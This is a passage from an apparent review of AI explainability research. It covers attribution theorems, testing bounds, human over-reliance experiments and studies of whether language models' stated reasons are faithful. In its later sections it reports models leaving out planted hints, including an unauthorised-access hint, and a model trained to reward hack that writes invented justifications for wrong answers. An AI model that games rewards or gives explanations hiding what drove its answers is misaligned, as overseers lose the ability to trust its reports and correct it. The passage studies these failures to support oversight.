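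In another respect, the standard is lenient. Günther and colleagues stress that informativeness is a minimum requirement. SHAP is informative about the lender's two-feature model because it narrows the three unknown scores to a single line of possibilities. But Models A and B both lie on that line, so the applicant still can't tell whether improving both facts would get her the loan.

### Attribution scores and random guessing

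SHAP is an attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its importance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what these numbers reveal about whether the model's score rises or falls when one feature changes near a given input. A refused applicant needs to know this to improve her chances, and an overseer needs to know something similar to tell whether a tag in the corner of a radiograph affects the diagnosis.

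The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's numbers add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average, as with the −0.35 above. A linear method gives each feature the number it would get on its own when the features don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

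A user might apply some rule to these numbers to decide whether a model's score "rises" or "falls". The rule has a lowest chance of being right among models whose score rises, and another among models whose score falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. A coin toss achieves 0.5 plus 0.5, so no rule can guarantee a higher total than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness forces the feature's number to equal the score minus the average score. If income is the only feature and an applicant scores 0.2 above average, her income gets +0.2 whether the score rises or falls with income at that point. With more features, the proof changes the model far from the input, but not near it, until the feature's number takes any desired value. Neural networks are flexible enough to allow this, but linear models aren't, and SHAP gives the right answer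 for them.

Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers, then compared these with what each method suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. Without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model, a user could not tell in advance which method would work.

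They also prove that a plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. This is compatible with the results of Günther and colleagues, because without a limit on curvature, nobody knows how small the change has to be.

Changing the feature and running the model again is more dependable. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a Lipschitz bound. By the same formula, a single pixel needs only five runs, so the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of features. An overseer who already suspects the tag can often avoid most of these runs by erasing it and running the model again.

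### Global explanations that are easier to find

Even a useful explanation may be too hard to compute. One kind of local explanation is a small set of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, keeps the model's decision about her the same with high probability, even if the other features change. The global version averages this probability over all applicants, so it identifies the features that determine the model's decisions in general.

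*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that the global version is easier to find than the local one for neural networks and collections of decision trees. With a fixed dataset and independent features, a procedure that adds one feature at a time finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For the local version, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

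A third invented lender, which refuses only applicants with both a low income and a short history, shows where the difference comes from. An applicant with a low income and a long history gets the loan, as do 75% of all applicants. But only 50% of people with low incomes get it, so fixing her income makes the decision on her loan harder to predict. A search that adds facts one at a time can therefore go wrong. Averaged over all applicants, though, fixing income raises the chance that two people get the same decision from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that an extra feature never lowers this average.

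Their approximation applies to a fixed dataset, which may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) extends the contrast to every combination of values the features could take. Its method needs only black-box access, and with high probability it finds a set of a given size that is nearly as good as the best one. It can also handle models like B, where neither income nor history alone helps predict the decision, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no basis for choosing the first. On nine real datasets, the method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the one-at-a-time search. It was far slower, though, and it too assumes the features are independent.

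A global explanation of this kind still doesn't describe a model's failure modes. Koriche and Bounia trained one of their networks on the COMPAS data about defendants. When two defendants shared three facts about age and earlier offences, the network's predictions for them agreed about 86% of the time, but the network was correct on only 62% of its test cases.

### How much testing rules out a rare failure

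If a model fails on 1 input in 1,000, the chance that it passes all 500 random test cases is 0.999^500, or about 61%. A developer could easily see 500 correct answers from a model that will fail about a thousand times in its next million uses.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p cases without a failure, which is enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 cases. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 in 3,000 to about 4.7 in 3,000.

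Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same caution applies to models, because someone who skims 3,000 answers will notice only the obvious failures.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. Suppose the developers of the X-ray model have repaired it and want to show that it now errs on fewer than 1% of tagged images. They need to test it on 300 tagged images and find no errors. Only 3% of radiographs carry the tag, so they would need a random sample of about 10,000 radiographs to get that many. Developers who know about the tag can collect 300 tagged images directly.

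Testers must also choose one test and its size in advance. For one test, 59 cases without an error are enough to bound an error rate below 5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which selects among many rules for accepting an image classifier's predictions, needs 171 because it allows for 315 candidate tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* bounds the probability that the next case will show a failure mode nobody has seen, even if testers check their results as they go and stop when they like. On records of coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring that bound below 10%. When a cheap automated judge did much of the labelling, it needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

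All these bounds hold only for the distribution that the testers sampled. If another hospital tags 30% of its images instead of 3%, the original X-ray model's overall error rate rises from 6% to 15.5%, even if its rates on tagged and untagged images stay the same. An overseer who knows both rates can calculate this increase beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* likewise allows for a change in the mix of tasks, but only if the testers know how the mix has changed and the change is bounded. Users who deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail aren't sampling at random, so their success rate could be far higher than any of these bounds.

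### Language models and other gaps in the theorems

Günther and colleagues proved their theorems for tabular data and left text and language models to future research. The theorems also concern what an observer can deduce from explanations when knowing only that the model belongs to some class. A trained network may be much simpler than its class allows, and its explanations would reveal more to an observer who knew that, but usually nobody can prove it for large networks. The theorems also don't cover white-box methods that examine the intermediate steps of a computation.

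These theorems apply even less to the reasons that language models write. Suppose a bank's language model writes that it refused an application because there was no proof of income. If it does refuse every such application, this reason works like an anchor with 100% precision, and the observer learns about a whole group of inputs at once. But a model can write a reason that had nothing to do with its decision, whereas a gradient is correct by construction because software computes it from the model itself. Since the written reason may be false, an observer can't safely use it to rule out any function. No theorem establishes how often such reasons are true, so researchers have to test whether they help people predict the model's other outputs.

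## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice that a single output is wrong, as a radiologist must before signing a report. They have also tested whether explanations help people notice that the model itself is defective, as an engineer must when deciding whether a hospital should use it. Explanations have often failed to make people better at rejecting wrong outputs, and have sometimes made them worse, though they can help when they make an answer easy to check. Explanations have helped people detect defective models mainly when somebody told them what defect to look for.

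### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up amounts such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

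People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its outputs, an ability that researchers call simulatability. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have improved their estimates, they followed it no more closely than other people. The test ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

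A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the model's workings did worse again. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who got it, seeing the workings made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

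The message helped without explaining any output, by telling people that an input was unusual, which is close to telling them that the input met a failure condition. The researchers knew which apartments to invent because they had inspected the model's workings and seen that it would overvalue bathrooms. So transparency hindered participants who were pricing one apartment, but it helped the researchers, who had more time and were looking for a failure mode. They could find one by inspection because the model was a short sum and not a large neural network.

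### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Some earlier experiments had given more encouraging results, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they have stopped thinking about individual cases.

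Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that LIME or a human expert had picked out. For the law school questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument for the AI's answer, written by a person.

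On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly raise scores on the other two tasks either.

These totals combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews in each set. If an explanation leads a person to get one more of the other 42 right and one more of these 8 wrong, their total stays the same, but they miss one more of the AI's mistakes. Accepting an AI's wrong output is called over-reliance.

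On book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to trust it less. The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree less often with its uncertain answers but did not significantly raise their accuracy, perhaps because people who doubt an answer still have to find the right one.

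The law school questions are probably the most relevant to language models, whose explanations are also arguments in prose. The arguments for wrong answers were as well written as those for right ones, so participants couldn't tell from the quality of the writing which answers to reject.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer. On this view, Bansal and colleagues saw no benefit because a person who reads a review closely enough to check the highlights could judge it without them.

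Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people over-relied on the AI equally with and without explanations. As the mazes got harder, explanations began to reduce over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

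Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. If the route leads out, it is right, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Some real outputs can be checked in a similar way, as when a programmer runs a test supplied with a piece of code or a lawyer looks up a passage that a model cites. But if a model highlights a pale patch low in the left lung, the radiologist still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia, which is most of the original task.

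Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its interface by asking users which one they prefer could choose one that helps them less.

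### Reading a language model's reasoning

More recent experiments have tested the reasoning that language models write. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a situation, along with a model's chain of thought and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had put one error into most of the chains by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail not in the picture or the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

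| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When a step was missing, 39% of people reported an error, but about 15% did so even when the reasoning was sound, so people were only modestly able to notice gaps. Missing steps were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models had produced unaided. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50% of reasoning chains that used words like "might" and "perhaps", but in only 41% of those that used words like "definitely", although they trusted both about equally.

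These detection rates may overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error. On the other hand, some participants may not have reported a missing step as an error because they thought it was too obvious to need stating. Everyone saw a chain of thought, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one made people better or worse at judging the verdicts.

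Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models. Missing steps were also the hardest errors for the models to detect. An AI checker given a general request to find errors caught 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt set out the possible types of error, the checker caught 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then reported errors in half of the sound chains.

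Even someone who reads every step carefully may misunderstand how a model used its reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not have caused the change.

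Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each about sentences in a model's reasoning. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on, and they could see how the later sentence would change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking longer did not help. When at least half of the participants chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% for Qwen-3's, so the result depends a good deal on the model.

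One question shows why the task was so hard. A problem says that James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the model later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. That sentence depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though most readers would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence in which the model restates the problem. The model could still read the distance in the problem itself if the restatement were removed, but without the remark it would have started on something else.

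This makes the experiment a strict test of one ability. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal that a model relied on a fact if the fact also appears elsewhere, and a different next sentence may still lead to the same final answer. So people may still be able to find a mistake in a model's arithmetic by reading its reasoning. The result is more worrying for investigators who want to know which consideration led a model to act, because the obvious reading may be wrong even when several investigators agree on it.

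Written reasoning gives people more to check than highlighted words do, and most participants noticed contradictions and invented details. But neither experiment compared people who saw reasoning with people who didn't, so the experiments can't show that reasoning reduces over-reliance, and they don't overturn the earlier results.

### Looking for a hidden defect

A spurious signal is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like the hospital tag in the invented X-ray example. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) investigated whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on such a signal. They deliberately built defective models so that they would know which flaw the explanations should reveal. The models estimated a child's stage of development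 from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knees, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

They then checked that each model had learned to use the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not put in the class paired with it in training. They added the signal and measured the share of images that the model switched to that class, which they call the spurious score. They counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

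Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution maps the pixels that mattered to an output. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions rank the training images that most affected an output. The researchers compared pairs of attribution maps using a visual similarity score, where identical images score 1. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods on the hand X-rays.

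| Measure | What it compares | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The defective model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map showing only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The defective and normal models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The two models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

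The maps highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove anything is wrong. The maps were poor at revealing the blur, even to someone who knew to look for it.

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer to the tag. The scores are less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.2 and 0.4, which by the researchers' own rule of thumb means the maps look only weakly alike. However, two normal models might also produce rather different maps. An engineer also usually has just one model and no normal version to compare it with.

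The other two types of explanation also depended on prior knowledge. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or stripes if the user tested for them, but not on the blur. Its results for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a defect. Influence functions could reveal the signal if the user chose an image that contained it and noticed that the top-ranked training images did too.

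Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend each of several dog-breed models for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw explanations of the models, and others saw only the models' predictions. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
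|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (attribution) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the defective models only when they had both a warning and TCAV, and the signal was visible. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of defective models from 4 to 3, which might be enough if a rating of 3 led a company to investigate further. But people who saw influence functions gave normal models the same rating, so these explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell good models from bad. People who had a warning but saw only predictions still gave the defective models a 4.

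Explanations therefore helped most when people already suspected a visible signal. But in that situation an engineer could measure the spurious score directly, as the researchers did. The results were weakest for signals nobody had thought of, where an explanation would be most valuable.

### A reply using trained detectors

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations do contain information about unknown signals. They replaced the human with a classifier, a program that learned to tell from an explanation whether the underlying model was defective. For each signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would give a score of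 50%.

The classifier identified defective models from attribution maps with 99% to 100% accuracy on one set of shapes and 72% to 83% on the other. Across both sets, its accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with a concept method. The classifier often succeeded even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the map.

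Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity scores. In their simple test of known-signal detection, maps of random noise scored 0.965, while perfect maps scored 1. This objection may matter less for the X-rays, because Adebayo and colleagues estimate that two images of random noise would score almost zero on their measure. The objection also doesn't affect their experiment with people, who gave their ratings without using the score.

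The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An attribution map can contain traces of a defect that people can't see. But the classifier in the reply had learned from 70 models with the same defect it was looking for. An engineer who doesn't know that hospital tags are a problem can't train 70 models to rely on them. A more convincing test would train the classifier on some kinds of signal and test it on a completely different kind.

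### How far the results apply to working overseers

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task or in AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal, Park and their colleagues all recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Adebayo and colleagues recruited more specialised participants, but only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners. A radiologist may know enough to reject an explanation that would persuade a layperson. Expertise in AI did not obviously help in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, where people familiar with models' reasoning did no better than the rest.

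The tasks were also short. The review experiments took participants about 13 minutes on average, and those who judged moral reasoning saw a single example. Someone who uses a system for months has more time to learn how it behaves. But Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, while a doctor may never find out which diagnoses were wrong. Their AI was also wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the law school questions. If a real system fails once in 500 cases, its overseer gets little practice at catching errors and may stop looking.

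*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to real work by having physicians question an AI-simulated patient aloud. The researchers look for diagnoses that match wrong suggestions the physicians could see. But the study still compares physicians with AI assistance to physicians without it, so it can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. That would require a third group who saw the advice without any explanation.

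Explanations have also become interactive. Readers can't question highlighted words or attribution maps, but a language model can answer follow-up questions and defend its answer at length. People might use such a conversation to expose a mistake, or the model might talk them out of a correct objection. Whether the model's stated reasons are faithful matters a great deal here, and none of these experiments measured that.

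## Tests of models' own explanations

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful without looking inside the model. They can plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Models usually leave the cue out. Researchers can also check whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers, and it usually does. The same model can produce both results, because it may describe its usual criteria fairly well and still omit whatever swayed it in an unusual case.

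### Planting a cue

The cue test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Because the researcher planted the hint, they can do this without knowing how the model works.

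Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning influenced the answer, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. If they alter a model's chain of thought partway through and the final answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on the altered part. A model can do well on this test and badly on one that checks whether it mentions a hint that influenced it. For example, it might rely on every step it wrote but leave out the hint that made it choose those steps.

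*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, applied the cue test to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a prompt that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. The table shows how often each model mentioned a hint that it had used.

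| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 25% | 39% |
| The type that includes unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Someone reading the chain of thought, then, usually would not have learned why the model chose its answer. Chains that omitted a hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

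Chen and colleagues expected that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also mention hints more often. To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it only for correct results. On two sets of test questions, the rate at which the model mentioned hints first rose by 63% and 41% relative to its starting value, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

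Anthropic also trained the model to reward hack, which means earning rewards in training without doing the intended task. They planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the model is given a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish. It writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint.

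A mention rate of 25% is far too low for someone who has to accept or reject one output, but it may be high enough for someone investigating the model. Suppose an investigator reads ten answers that a hint has changed. If each has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. At a rate of 2%, the chance is 18%, and the investigator would have to read about 150 affected answers to reach 95%. These figures are optimistic, because the 25% is an average over different kinds of hint. If the model almost never mentions one kind, reading more answers won't help much. The investigator also has to find the affected answers among all the others.

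### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Researchers disagree about how far these results discredit chains of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues state their position in the title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought is highly informative when the task requires written reasoning.

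A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without working anything out, so it can leave the hint out of its written reasoning and still give the same answer. The same is true of the reward-hacking experiment, where the model had been trained to choose the hinted answer until it did so almost every time. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning. It also lists the artificial set-up, the multiple-choice format and the small range of models and hints as limitations.

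Suppose a bank's language model has to add up three years of an applicant's income in several currencies and compare the total with the repayments on a loan. If it can't do all of this internally, it has to write down subtotals and use them in later steps. Anyone can check whether it relies on a subtotal by changing it and seeing whether the final total changes. In this case the chain of thought is part of the calculation, so a reader who finds a mistake in it has probably found why the total is wrong.

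But the model only has to write down what it needs for later steps. It could show all of its arithmetic and still favour applicants with certain surnames without mentioning surnames. Its account of a calculation also need not match what happened internally. Researchers found that one model described the schoolbook method for an addition it had done another way. METR's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a long, complicated plan to show up in a chain of thought, including a harmful one, but not to expect the same of a simple bias.

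The finding that models mention hints less often on harder questions may not count against METR's view. A multiple-choice question can be hard because the model lacks a fact, and writing out more steps won't supply it. A better test would use tasks that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Cue tests become less useful as models improve, because a test only yields data when the cue changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often with newer models. If a hint changes only four answers out of 1,000, researchers have too few cases to estimate how often the model admits to using it. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it has no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

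Their own test starts from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. It works as follows:

1. A model receives a question, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease. It gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers take another question from the same data that differs from the original in at most two facts, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
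3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees both questions and the model's answer to the original, and predicts its answer to the new one. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the new question, and the researchers check the predictions.

The measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

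A_with is the predictor's accuracy when it sees the explanation, and A_without is its accuracy when it doesn't. The denominator is the error rate without the explanation, so the gain is the proportion of those errors that the explanation removes. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, or 30%. The same rise from 0.90 would give a gain of 90%, because there were fewer errors to remove. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

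The gain is also a net figure. In 1,000 predictions, the explanations might have corrected 90 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 60. The gain is 30% either way, but someone who relies on the explanations would be much worse off in the second case if wrong predictions are harmful and nobody catches them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered incomes, employees who might leave their jobs, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. They averaged the results over five predictor models so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's quirks.

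Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the share of correct predictions rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it wrote for users. Averaged over all the models, the gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest on the medical dataset about diabetes (42.8%). Some combinations of model and dataset showed no detectable gain.

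Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. But this variation explains less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues examined. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the model's explanations.

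### What a model knows about itself

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any special knowledge of the model. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and explains that chest pain in a man of the patient's age is a warning sign. A doctor who had never seen the model could have written the same explanation, and it would help a predictor just as much. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

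| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better than the substitutes in every family, even when a stronger model wrote the substitute. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The Gemma 3 models write no chain of thought before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading one.

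However, the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned could therefore have come from an outsider, perhaps because models that give the same answer tend to have similar reasons for it. This information still helps an overseer predict the model, but it does little to reveal a habit peculiar to that model. Only the model's own explanation could do that, and having it gave a small advantage on average.

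Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, those that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and around 7% for most of the larger models. An overseer reading a larger model's explanations probably won't know which ones are highly misleading.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. The two answers suggest that the model took the pedestrians' sex into account, which its explanation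 gave no reason to suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Misleading explanations are more common in some kinds of cases than in others. When models predicted whether breast cancer would return, their explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading if the second patient differed from the first in radiation therapy. When they predicted incomes, the risk went up if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and weren't trying to hide social bias. The trolley example may be an exception.

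### Asking a model what would change its answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked models for counterfactual explanations. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own classification by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited text. The texts were film reviews, which the model labelled as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences, for which it judged how one related to the other. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if it changed the model's classification.

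The study covered ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among the Qwen 3 models but none among the commercial ones. They suggest that size stops making much difference once a model reaches a modest level of ability.

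Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the main reason for its classification before it edited the text. The edits then overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. So the instruction made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A company that judged explanations by their plausibility could easily adopt such an instruction and think it had improved them.

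Changing the classification is a fairly easy test to pass. A model can turn "I loved it" into "I hated it" without knowing anything about how it classifies reviews, since almost any classifier would respond to that edit. In Günther and colleagues' terms, the edit is only a weak counterfactual. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but they don't claim that these were the smallest edits that would have worked.

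### Why the results differ

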